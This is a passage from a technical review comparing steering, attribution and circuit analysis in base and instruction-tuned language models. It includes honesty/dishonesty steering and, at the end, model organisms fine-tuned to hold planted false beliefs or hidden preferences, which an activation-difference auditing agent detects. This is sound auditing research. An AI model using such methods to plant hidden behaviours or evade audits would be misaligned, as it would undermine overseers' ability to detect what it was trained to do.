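|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors fail on more than half of the combinations even by the loosest standard. The second row shows that the settings cause many of these failures. But the search covered eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model, and the test set for each task had only 50 word pairs. An accuracy of 50% on 50 items has a standard error of 7 points, so the best result from that many settings will be partly due to luck. Choosing the settings on separate data would probably give lower figures.

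The clearest example of a finding that did not carry over is that a handful of heads can carry the capitals task. In GPT-J, which the original study examined closely, two of the 448 heads are almost enough. The method still works in Mistral 7B v0.3, but the function vector for the same task has no effect until it includes 128 heads, and it keeps improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model.

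### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Eleven of the 36 models are instruction-tuned versions of other models in the set. On average, function vectors worked better in the tuned version, especially where they worked badly in the base model. The advantage was largest for vectors built from many heads, which might mean that tuning spreads the information about a task over more heads. Task vectors showed the opposite pattern, working as well as or worse than in the base model in most cases. (This comparison leaves out two of the pairs, because software changes prevented Da Silva and colleagues from replicating the method on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.)

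Instruction tuning therefore has no single effect on steering, even for two methods that both summarise examples in a prompt. One difference is that a function vector is added to the existing activation, while a task vector replaces it. Replacement could do more harm after tuning if the original activation carries something a tuned model needs, such as information about the answer's format, but this is a guess that Da Silva and colleagues don't test.

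They don't test whether a model's family matters more than its tuning either. That would require comparing the typical gap between base and tuned versions with the typical gap between base models of different families. They do establish that base models differ greatly from one another. They looked for a cause in architectural features such as the number of layers, the type of attention and the size of the vocabulary, and found no pattern. They could not separate the effects of these features from those of training data, because each family has its own training data.

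### Instruction vectors in OLMo 2

Following one model through its training avoids that problem, since the architecture and pretraining data stay the same. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, did this with a new kind of function vector, which uses a written instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" instead of examples. They replaced the shuffled examples with text that gives no information about the task, such as random tokens, Wikipedia passages or instructions for another task. The rest of the method stayed the same, with 20 heads and about 50 tasks.

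In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without any instruction from below 20% to above 50%. They worked much better in tuned models than in base models. Davidson and colleagues traced this improvement across four public versions of OLMo 2 7B. Vectors from the base model had the weakest effect, those from the SFT version did better, and those from the DPO version did better still. The final round of reinforcement learning changed little. Ordinary function vectors, which come from examples, worked in all four versions.

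One might expect this simply because a base model cannot follow instructions. For OLMo 2 that is wrong. When the instruction was in the prompt, the models' accuracy was:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% | 84% |

The OLMo 2 base model does these simple tasks from an instruction almost as well as the final version, yet it yields a worse vector. So tuning must have changed how or where the model represents the instruction. Davidson and colleagues found a change in location across their models. In base models, the heads that matter only for instructions are on average several layers deeper than the heads that matter for examples, while in tuned models the two groups are at almost the same depth. This could make a tuned model's instruction vector more effective where they added it, a third of the way through the model.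 It can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned Llama models kept their advantage when they chose the best layer for each model.

Davidson and colleagues also added instruction vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the vectors produce in the tuned models. In the Llama 3.2 models, the effect was close to zero or slightly negative. Where the method worked, the base model could evidently use a good instruction vector, but the extraction procedure had failed to find one in the base model's own activations. Refusal directions behave similarly. Those from chat models can steer base models, but those from base models mostly fail in chat models. Vector length may explain part of the difference between base and tuned instruction vectors, because Davidson and colleagues added each vector at its original length.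 Comparing the vectors at equal length would show how much of the difference comes from direction.

### Honesty steering in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 allows a more detailed comparison because its developers released checkpoints for both a conversational and a reasoning version. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) used them to test a method that trains the steering intervention.

Clark starts with 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one phrase, "You are honest" or "You are dishonest". The method then learns small rotations and rescalings of certain weight matrices, with an adjustable number that sets their direction. It trains these changes to shift the difference between the two prompts' activations in opposite directions at +1 and −1, and penalises them for altering the next-token probabilities too much. No one labels which answers are honest. The test uses 1,360 moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers, in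 which honesty often conflicts with another value.

Clark's measure, Steering F1, rewards answers that flip in the intended direction and penalises other flips. In simplified form, suppose that 10 of 100 answers about honesty flip as intended and 4 flip the wrong way, while 6 answers flip on control questions such as a favourite colour. The net number of correct flips is 6. Precision is 6/(6 + 6) = 0.5, recall is 6/100 = 0.06, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.06 / 0.56 ≈ 0.11, or 11 on Clark's scale. (The full version also weights flips by the model's confidence.)

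These are the results for the 7B models, where the base model scored 0.0:

| Training stage | Conversational version, F1 | Honesty answers flipped | Reasoning version, F1 | Honesty answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.8 | 5.3% | 4.2 | 9.6% |
| DPO | 0.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 | 3.6% |
| Final | 0.3 | 2.5% | 6.4 | 14.5% |

Clark suggests that safety training in the conversational version adds filters that detect attempts to change the model's persona, while reasoning training leaves the internal structure more flexible. The table fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the scores differ by at most 6.1 and the table reports no repeated runs. On other models, F1 typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 across runs that differed only in random seed.

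The base model's zero is also hard to interpret. Clark thinks it may reflect a lack of instruction following, which seems reasonable for a method that depends on the phrase "You are honest". But AntiPaSTO's default settings often make training unstable on models with more than about 4 billion parameters, such as OLMo 3 7B, so the zero could also come from a failed training run.

The conversational model starts its SFT from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so the drop from 4.2 to 1.8, if it is real, comes from the extra training on conversations.

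DPO lowered F1 in both versions of OLMo 3, but it improved instruction vectors in OLMo 2. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in model, method and target behaviour, but they make it hard to generalise about whether a training stage makes a model easier or harder to steer. Preference training might well help a vector that steers towards an ordinary task and hinder one that steers towards dishonesty.

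### Steering a model towards another tool

Developers mostly train tool calling into chat models, so one would expect a large gap between base and tuned versions. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of tools, such as a weather service and a translator, and a request that needed one of them. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the end of two or three example requests. For a new request, they then added 0.7 times the difference between two tools' averages to the last-layer activation at the last prompt token.

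Across eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, the models named the chosen tool in at most 1% of cases, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

The tool names set the upper end of the range. Steering at the last layer changes only the first token the model writes, and four of the 15 tool names begin with "get". Steering can switch a request for one of these four only to the 11 other tools, which makes 4 × 11 = 44 possible switches. It can switch a request for one of the 11 to any of the other 10 or to a single "get" tool, which adds 11 × 11 = 121. The maximum is therefore 165 of 210 switches, or 79%. The three strongest models reached 161 to 163, so this test cannot show which of them is easiest to steer.

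Base models were harder to steer than their tuned versions, but the gap was smallest at 27 billion parameters, where base models sometimes matched them. Wu and colleagues could identify the right tool from the activations of smaller Gemma and Llama base models, even though these models rarely wrote the right call. At middle layers, average activations from a base model also kept most of their accuracy when used to identify tools in its tuned version. This is limited evidence that base models prepare a tool call, because a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well. A request about rain probably needs the weather tool, and a base model can represent that topic without preparing a call.

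Steering is also harder to test on models that fail to write tool calls, since a model that doesn't produce tool names can't switch between them. Wu and colleagues wrote the start of the answer for base models to check whether they failed only on the format. Gemma still failed, while the base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote calls well even without this help. The difference may come from pretraining, since the developers of Qwen2 included instruction data at that stage. If so, a "base" Qwen model may have more in common with a tuned Gemma than the label suggests, and the gap between base and tuned versions would be smaller for Qwen than for Gemma.

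The tuned models also differ from one another, and the ranking changes with the tools. These are the percentages of pairs that switched:

| Tuned model | 15 artificial tools | Airline tools | Retail tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% | 70% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 47% | 43% |

The airline and retail columns use tools from a public benchmark and only 30 pairs each, so differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance, but chance could not easily explain the gap between 10% and 77% on the retail tools. Gemma 3 27B does best on the artificial tools and worst on the airline tools. A steering result for one model is thus a poor guide to another, even when both are instruction-tuned.

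The steering vector affects the model's choice of tool in the middle layers, but at the last layer, where steering works best, it mostly makes the target tool's name more likely. To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues built a second direction from the output weights of the tool names alone. It switched at least as many pairs as the steering vector at the last layer, but fewer in the middle layers of three models. They then removed the part of the steering vector that points along the output weights of all 15 names and restored the vector's original length. In the middle layers where the steering vector's lead had been largest, 92–100% of the switches remained, but at the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched.

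### Variation between prompts

An average success rate can hide large differences between prompts. In the tool-calling study, testing on a different example request changed the success rate by up to 19 percentage points. The tool averages for send_email and send_message were nearly parallel, and steering never switched the model's choice from one to the other.

For vectors that come from averages, one cause is that the prompts disagree about the direction. Clark cites a 2025 study by Braun and colleagues, who found that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each pair of contrasting prompts gives a difference of length 1, and that any two of these differences have an average cosine of ρ. The steering vector m is the mean of n differences, so

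‖m‖² = (1/n²)(n + n(n − 1)ρ) ≈ ρ for large n

The average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector m is ‖m‖, or about √ρ. With ρ = 0.81, the typical prompt's difference has a cosine of 0.9 with the steering vector, an angle of 26°. With ρ = 0.09, the cosine is 0.3 and the angle is 73°, so the vector is a poor match for most of the prompts that produced it. More prompts would make the average more accurate but wouldn't make the individual differences more alike.

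Tuning could raise ρ for some behaviours. A base model that refuses only a fifth of harmful requests has a refusal component in only some of its differences, while a chat model that refuses nearly all of them has one in nearly all of its differences. Researchers could easily check this by computing ρ in both versions before steering either. Steering could still fail when ρ is high, because a consistent direction may have little influence on the output.

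The results of trained interventions also vary with the random seed. On Gemma 3 1B, Clark trained AntiPaSTO to steer towards friendliness and got a mean F1 of 12.8 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.1. For courage, the mean was 7.3 and the standard deviation was 9.5. A single run on a base model and another on its tuned version could differ this much by chance.

### Steering compared with prompting

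A user of a chat model can also ask for the behaviour, so a refitted steering method should be compared with a prompt. Clark reports that on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompts written by a language model could outperform existing steering methods at making a model bring up a given concept. Da Silva and colleagues cite the same benchmark as evidence that SAEs steer less well than simple baselines such as prompting.

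Even with the best settings, function vectors performed as well as five examples in the prompt in only 28% of combinations. Davidson and colleagues' instruction vectors brought the best models to just over 50%, while written instructions brought most of the tuned models above 80%. These vectors are useful for studying how a model represents a task, but prompting is a better way to get the model to do it.

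Clark's results are more favourable to steering. On honesty in Gemma 3 1B, AntiPaSTO had an F1 of 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a prompt written by a language model and 4.5 for a simple one. A plain steering vector scored zero. AntiPaSTO also beat both kinds of prompt on four of the five other values tested.

The advantage looks smaller in the underlying counts. AntiPaSTO flipped 29.9% of the answers about honesty, three times the simple prompt's 10.0%. On the control questions, where no answers should have changed, it flipped 47.0%, three and a half times the prompt's 13.4%. By this comparison, AntiPaSTO is stronger than the simple prompt but no more selective.

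The same problem affects the example Clark uses to argue that steering works where prompting fails. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 moved in the same direction whether the prompt asked it to be honest or dishonest. AntiPaSTO moved it in opposite directions, from −0.2 to +0.6 on a logarithmic scale, a range of 0.8. But the same settings moved answers unrelated to honesty at least as much, by 1.6 for arbitrary preferences and 1.0 for mathematics questions.

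## Finding the components that cause an output

Attribution traces an output back to its causes, the opposite direction from steering. Input attribution scores each token of the prompt for its influence on the answer. Component attribution does the same for parts of the model, such as layers, attention heads or the connections between them.

### Scoring tokens and scoring components

The simplest way to score a token is masking, which means removing the token, running the model again and recording how much less likely the answer becomes. Gradients estimate this for all tokens in one backward pass. Both methods can fail when two words carry the same information. Suppose a model's score for "this review is positive" is

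s = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" are present and 0 if they are absent. With both words present, removing either one leaves s at 1, so masking gives both a score of 0. The gradients are also 0, because s has reached its ceiling. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from an empty input to the real one. Here the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each word scores 0.5.

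Activation patching applies the idea of masking to components. After patching many of them, a researcher can collect the important ones into a circuit, a part of the model that can perform some task without the rest. Because a circuit is a list of heads, layers and connections rather than a vector, a tuned model can run the base model's circuit with its own weights, so a rotation that would ruin a copied probe may not affect the circuit.

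### Causal tracing in three runs

The maps of factual knowledge that Du and colleagues compared come from a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It needs a true and a false statement that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence about Seattle. Four solved examples come before the statement and the words "This statement is:" after it, so that the model answers TRUE or FALSE. There are three runs:

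1. The model reads the Paris sentence, and the researcher stores the activation at every layer and token.
2. The model reads the Seattle sentence and should answer FALSE.
3. The model reads the Seattle sentence again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the stored one from the same layer and token of the Paris run.

The result of the third run is log(P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)). In a made-up example, the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.02 on the Seattle sentence, a log ratio of −3.9. Patching the activation at the city's name raises the probability to 0.9 and the log ratio to 2.2, so this location affects the output. Patching at "The" changes nothing, because the two sentences, and therefore their activations, are identical up to that point. Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of these effects, which Du and colleagues averaged over many sentence pairs.

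The influential locations were at the subject, the object and the last token. The maps of Mistral-7B's base and instruct versions matched as closely as Llama's, with correlations of at least 0.98. The SFT versions' maps were nearly as close to those of their base models, except that Mistral's had a correlation of −0.08 with its base model's on negated Spanish translations. Causal tracing only works on a model that can do the task, and Mistral's SFT version gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so almost any patch appeared to produce the answer TRUE.

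### Why matching locations do not prove matching computation

Some of this agreement follows from how transformers work. The two sentences differ only in the city's name, so the activations entering the first layer differ only there. After the last layer, only the last token's activation affects the answer. Any transformer that does the task must therefore carry the difference from the city's name to the last token. The maps can still differ in how early the difference moves and which tokens it passes through, but this shared requirement makes a high correlation between them less surprising. Comparing Llama's map with Mistral's would be a useful baseline, because the two models were trained separately.

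Du and colleagues also processed the maps in a way that hides differences. They scaled each map to its own range and set everything in the lower half to zero, which removes any differences at the weaker locations. Correlation also ignores overall strength. If the best patch raises the log ratio from −4 to 4 in one model and only from −4 to −1 in another, the maps can be identical, even though the second model still answers FALSE. Individual locations in the Llama maps differed by up to half the scale.

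Patching between models gives better evidence. It works from base to tuned but often fails from tuned to base. Du and colleagues conclude that tuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts and have also developed new ones.

A small example shows how this can happen even when the maps are identical. Suppose a base model's score for TRUE is the first coordinate of an activation, and the tuned model's score is the sum of the first two. On a true statement, the base model's activation is (4, 0) and the tuned model's is (1, 3). Each model scores its own activation 4, and patching within either model works equally well. The base activation also scores 4 in the tuned model, but the tuned activation scores only 1 in the base model, because the base model's score doesn't include the second coordinate.

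Du and colleagues suggest that developers could correct a fact in a base model and carry the edit over to the tuned version. The successful patches make this plausible, though replacing an activation during one run differs from editing weights.

Their study of confidence has a similar problem. Tuned models tend to be more confident than their base models, and a group of "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward block may be one cause. These neurons write along directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero, so they make the final activation longer without favouring any particular token. The model then divides the activation by its length, which shrinks all the token scores. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. Doubling the activation's length this way halves the scores to 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to 0.73.

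Du and colleagues identified entropy neurons by taking the quarter of the block's neurons with the largest output weights, then selecting the 10 of those with the least direct effect on the choice of token. In five comparisons of a base model with a tuned version, 8 to 10 of the 10 neurons were the same and had very similar weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

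That claim seems too strong, because the test uses only the weights. Fine-tuning changes weights in small steps, so the overlap should be large. A neuron with the same weights can still be barely active in one model and very active in the other, which is the difference between 0.88 and 0.73 in the example above. Recording the neurons' activity on the same prompts, or switching them off in both models, would test the explanation more directly.

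### A circuit that survived fine-tuning

The best-known case of a preserved circuit comes from an older paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studied entity tracking in Llama-7B. The prompt places seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

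They worked backwards from the output. They first found the attention heads that most directly affect the answer, then the heads that affect those, and so on, and then removed the redundant ones. This left 72 heads in four groups. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average, kept all the feed-forward blocks, and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B:

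| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small add-on matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size had an accuracy of at most 0.01.

Vicuna is the only chat model of the three, and its result is close to perfect. But conversation training barely changed its accuracy on this task, so there was little improvement for a new mechanism to explain. The arithmetic models improved by 16 points, and the base model's circuit captures only 6 or 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in these two models from scratch, they found about 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Someone who studied only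 the base model would have missed more than half of these heads.

They also checked what the heads do. For example, they ran the model on the original prompt and patched in activations from a prompt that asked about an object at a different position in the list. If the answer changes to the object at the new position, the patched heads carry the position rather than the object's name or the box's label. In all four models, the middle groups of heads carried the position, and the last group used it to retrieve the object. This is much stronger evidence of a shared computation than a matching list of heads.

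Finally, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. So patching from tuned to base worked here, although it often failed for Du and colleagues. The results may differ because Prakash and colleagues replaced only the outputs of selected heads, while Du and colleagues replaced the whole activation at a token. Arithmetic training may also change a model's representations less than full post-training does.

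### What a high faithfulness score can hide

More recent studies usually define faithfulness with a baseline:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every component disrupted. If m is 5 for the full model, −1 for the disrupted model and 4 for the circuit, then f = 5/6 ≈ 0.83. This is the earlier recovery formula, with the full model in place of the native tool.

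Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a faithful circuit corresponds to a single mechanism. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, found a circuit on one task and scored it on another. In Llama, with circuits of 5% of the model's connections, the results for addition and for a version of the box task were:

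| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A half-and-half mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the first two circuits works on the other's task, so the model must do the two tasks in different ways. The circuit from the mixture does well on both. About 98% of its connections appear in at least one of the other two circuits, so it is mostly the two mechanisms combined.

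The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of each task with different wording, difficulty or subject matter and compared 136 pairs of circuits. In 43 pairs, each circuit was faithful on the other's variant. In 86 pairs, this worked in only one direction, and in 7 it failed in both. For Qwen, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. (A failure here means a drop larger than sampling noise, so some of the 86 may be small.)

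This makes base and tuned models harder to compare. Tuning might change how a model handles some prompts and not others, and an average faithfulness score could hide the change. A chat template also alters a prompt at least as much as many of these variants do. If a base model's circuit scores badly on a chat model with its template, the cause may be the format rather than the tuning. Separating the two requires testing both models on both formats.

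Rai and colleagues show that running circuit discovery from scratch on instruction-tuned models can find faithful circuits, at least for completions such as "10 + 50 =". But they did not include the base versions of the two instruct models, so they could not tell whether tuning had changed the circuits. All four models in the circuit track of MIB, the standard benchmark for comparing methods (2025), are base models, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). A method's rank on MIB may not be the same on chat models.

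### Carrying circuits to a larger model

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried a harder kind of transfer, from a smaller model to a larger one with different components. They gave each component of the small model an importance score and trained a matrix that converts these scores into scores for the large model. Training rewarded the matrix for choosing components that preserve the large model's predictions. The test measure is the average faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. From the 1B to the 3B version of Llama 3, across six tasks, the averages were:

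| Source of the 3B model's circuit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random matrix | 0.25 |
| Found directly in the 3B model | 0.38 |
| Carried over, matrix trained on the same task | 0.38 |
| Carried over, matrix trained on the other five tasks | 0.44 |

The carried circuits do better than the native ones, which Shao and colleagues had labelled an upper bound. This result is as much evidence about the native method as about transfer. On addition, the carried circuit scored 0.51, the native one 0.26 and the random one 0.25. Because the native circuit barely beats the random one, the recovery formula would give a meaningless value of (0.51 − 0.25)/(0.26 − 0.25) = 26.

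The matrix can also learn which components of the large model matter in general, regardless of the source circuit. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores, the result on a set of easy science questions was still 0.40, compared with 0.47 without scrambling. On subtraction, scrambling removed the whole gain. Transfer was weaker in the Qwen2.5 family and between models that differed more in size.

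A base model and its tuned version have the same components, so researchers can copy the scores without learning a matrix. That should make transfer easier. The Vicuna result fits this expectation, but Shao and colleagues' experiments don't test it.

### Input attribution before and after tuning

There is much less direct evidence about input attribution. A useful comparison would be to score the tokens of the same prompts in a base model and its instruction-tuned version, then check whether the high-scoring tokens matter equally in each.

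*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) comes closest to answering this report's question. It applies integrated gradients to a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one set of word-importance scores from the other. In its example, the fine-tuned model's scores are highest for "headache", but the word whose importance grew most is "mild". Finding that change requires scores from both versions, but the example doesn't establish that the scores are equally accurate in both.

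Differences in confidence can also distort such a subtraction. With two possible answers, the gradient of a probability P equals P(1 − P) times the gradient of the log odds. That factor is 0.24 at P = 0.6 and 0.05 at P = 0.95. If tuning only raises the model's confidence from 0.6 to 0.95, all the gradients of P shrink about fivefold, and every word seems less important. Taking gradients of the log odds avoids this.

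Other studies test input attribution on one version of a model. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares many methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the correct answer's token as the target. Its test on factual questions masks ordinary tokens but not special ones. This is reasonable for finding the relevant words, but the test can't show whether a method correctly scores the chat template, whose closing tokens strongly affect refusals.

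Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show how uncertain such tests are even when the model stays the same. They keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, remove the rest and measure how much of the prediction remains. They then repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beats, so 50% is no better than chance. The win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Gradients often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

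How tokens are removed also matters. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention scores for Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The scores had a win rate of 86% when they deleted the other tokens and 43% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. Both kinds of edited input are unlike normal text, and a tuned model may react to them differently from its base model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by training their own model with masked tokens, so that it learns to handle missing tokens. Most base and chat models have had no such training.

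Basu and Chakraborty include the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but don't compare it with the instruction-tuned version. In the base model, gradient attribution had a win rate of 97% on the sentence-pair task and 46% on short film reviews. Because results vary this much between tasks, comparing base and tuned models on a single task would mean little.

### Answers with no single target token

Most of these methods need a target, usually the next token. The next token is a suitable target when a base model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but a chat model may begin its answer with "The". Attribution for that first token would mostly explain why the model answered in a full sentence rather than why it chose Paris.

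One solution is to score a whole fixed answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris", by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Using the same answer for the base and tuned models would at least ensure that both sets of scores relate to the same text. If each model writes its own answer, differences between the scores may only reflect different wording.

Another option is to use a set of acceptable tokens. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that determines whether the next noun should refer to something living or non-living. "The victim was examined by the" could continue with "doctor" or "officer", so they took the average score of over 400 nouns for people and subtracted the average score of a similar number of nouns for things. In four models they found circuits that recover at least 85% of this difference,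 but the circuits transferred only partly between models. The same approach might work for refusals, with common openings of refusals in one set and common openings of helpful answers in the other.

Longer answers are harder to explain because their early sentences influence the later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from the prompt through the intermediate steps to the conclusion. In tests that delete sentences from the input, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average. The tests did not compare base and tuned versions of the same model.

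*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) studies Vicuna, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 answering questions about a supplied text. In each model, a single attention head attends strongly to the passage containing the answer. Reading off that head's attention gives a separate attribution for each generated token without extra computation, and this did better than other methods on several question-answering benchmarks. But the head also attends to the answer in the text when the model answers from memory instead, so it can point to a passage that the model did not use.

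## Tests with planted answers

Rai and colleagues could tell that a faithful circuit combined two mechanisms only because they had mixed the two kinds of prompt themselves. Usually nobody knows how a language model does a task, so researchers test an interpretability tool by planting a mechanism or an odd behaviour and checking whether the tool finds it.

### Transformers with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers write these programs in RASP, a language made up of operations a transformer can perform. They then know which attention head or feed-forward block carries out each step, and can compare a tool's explanation with the known answer.

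Compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features overlap. A tool might do well on such models just by looking for nonzero values. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to carry out the compiled programs, with each step assigned to a particular component.

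The training uses patching. It replaces the value of one program step with that step's value on another input, does the same to the transformer component assigned to that step, and penalises the transformer if its output differs from the program's.

This alone doesn't guarantee that the transformer uses only the planted circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 in one step, and the transformer outputs A + B − C, where A = 3x + 2 is the assigned component and B and C both equal x. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Patching in A from a run on x = 4 gives 14, the correct output for x = 4. But patching in B from that run gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. B affects the output without belonging to the planted circuit, so the benchmark would mark a tool wrong for correctly reporting B. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues add a second penalty that applies whenever patching an unassigned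 component changes the output.

They tested five automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of these 86 models. ACDC, which uses patching to decide which connections to keep, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. That ranking was much less clear in an earlier comparison without planted circuits. The plain gradient approximation to patching did poorly, while a version with integrated gradients came close to ACDC, as the earlier film-review example would suggest.

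A good score on these models doesn't show that a tool will work on an instruction-tuned language model. The only circuit in the collection that comes from research on a real language model runs in a transformer with six layers and 64-dimensional activations. Each model does a single task, so it has too few features for them to overlap, and overlapping features are the problem that SAEs are meant to solve. The other models read short artificial sequences, and none of the models has been instruction-tuned. Researchers still use both kinds of model, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

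The second penalty also applies only to inputs from the planted task. On other inputs, the unassigned components may do anything, so an explanation that is correct for the task could be wrong.

### An explanation that fits only familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, give an example of such a failure. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep, and tested whether the models could predict the correct closing bracket. To do this, the first layer appears to compute how deeply nested each position is, and the second appears to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth.

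An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier one to determine how much weight to give each token. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions along which they varied most in 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. Someone could plot those directions, see that they track nesting depth, and reasonably conclude that they explain the head.

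On patterns that had not appeared in training, the original model was still almost always right, but the simplified one often gave different answers. Anyone using the simplified model to explain the original would therefore have predicted failures that the original doesn't have.

A different simplification had the opposite problem, making the model look more capable than it was. Attention normally spreads over several tokens, but Friedman and colleagues restricted it to the single highest-scoring one. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model slightly more often.

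The first failure resembles the coverage problem in Armstrong and colleagues' maps between models, which lose directions that vary little in the data used to fit them. The second failure must have another cause, because the simplification in that case isn't fitted to data.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. They did not study instruction tuning, but an explanation that describes a base model accurately on web pages could also be wrong on conversations, even before tuning changes the model's weights.

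### Reading the planted topic from unrelated text

Model organisms allow similar tests on full-sized language models. The planted answer is a behaviour here and not a circuit, so the tool has to reveal what the model learned to do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can be surprisingly easy. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

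1. Run the model on 10,000 web texts before and after the fine-tuning that planted the behaviour, and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the earlier activations from the later ones and average the differences at each position, which gives five vectors.
3. Insert each vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it finds at the last token, and list the most likely words.
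4. Add each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests.

The vectors are related to the planted behaviour even though the web texts have nothing to do with it. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes from synthetic documents. Its list of words included "Culinary", and with steering on, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista with text about a cake-baking method. Another model had trained only on lists of numbers, which gave it a hidden preference for cats, and its list included "cat" and "kitty".

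Minder and colleagues gave these outputs to an agent running on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. They tested the agent on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Other agents could only question the models and read their ordinary answers.

| Agent | Identified the broad aim | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
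| With the lens, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The paper's abstract reports an advantage of over 30 times on details, but that ratio is imprecise because the 1% presumably represents only one or two runs out of 165. Each of the 33 organisms had five runs, and one whole organism would be 3%. The gap is still large enough to be convincing.

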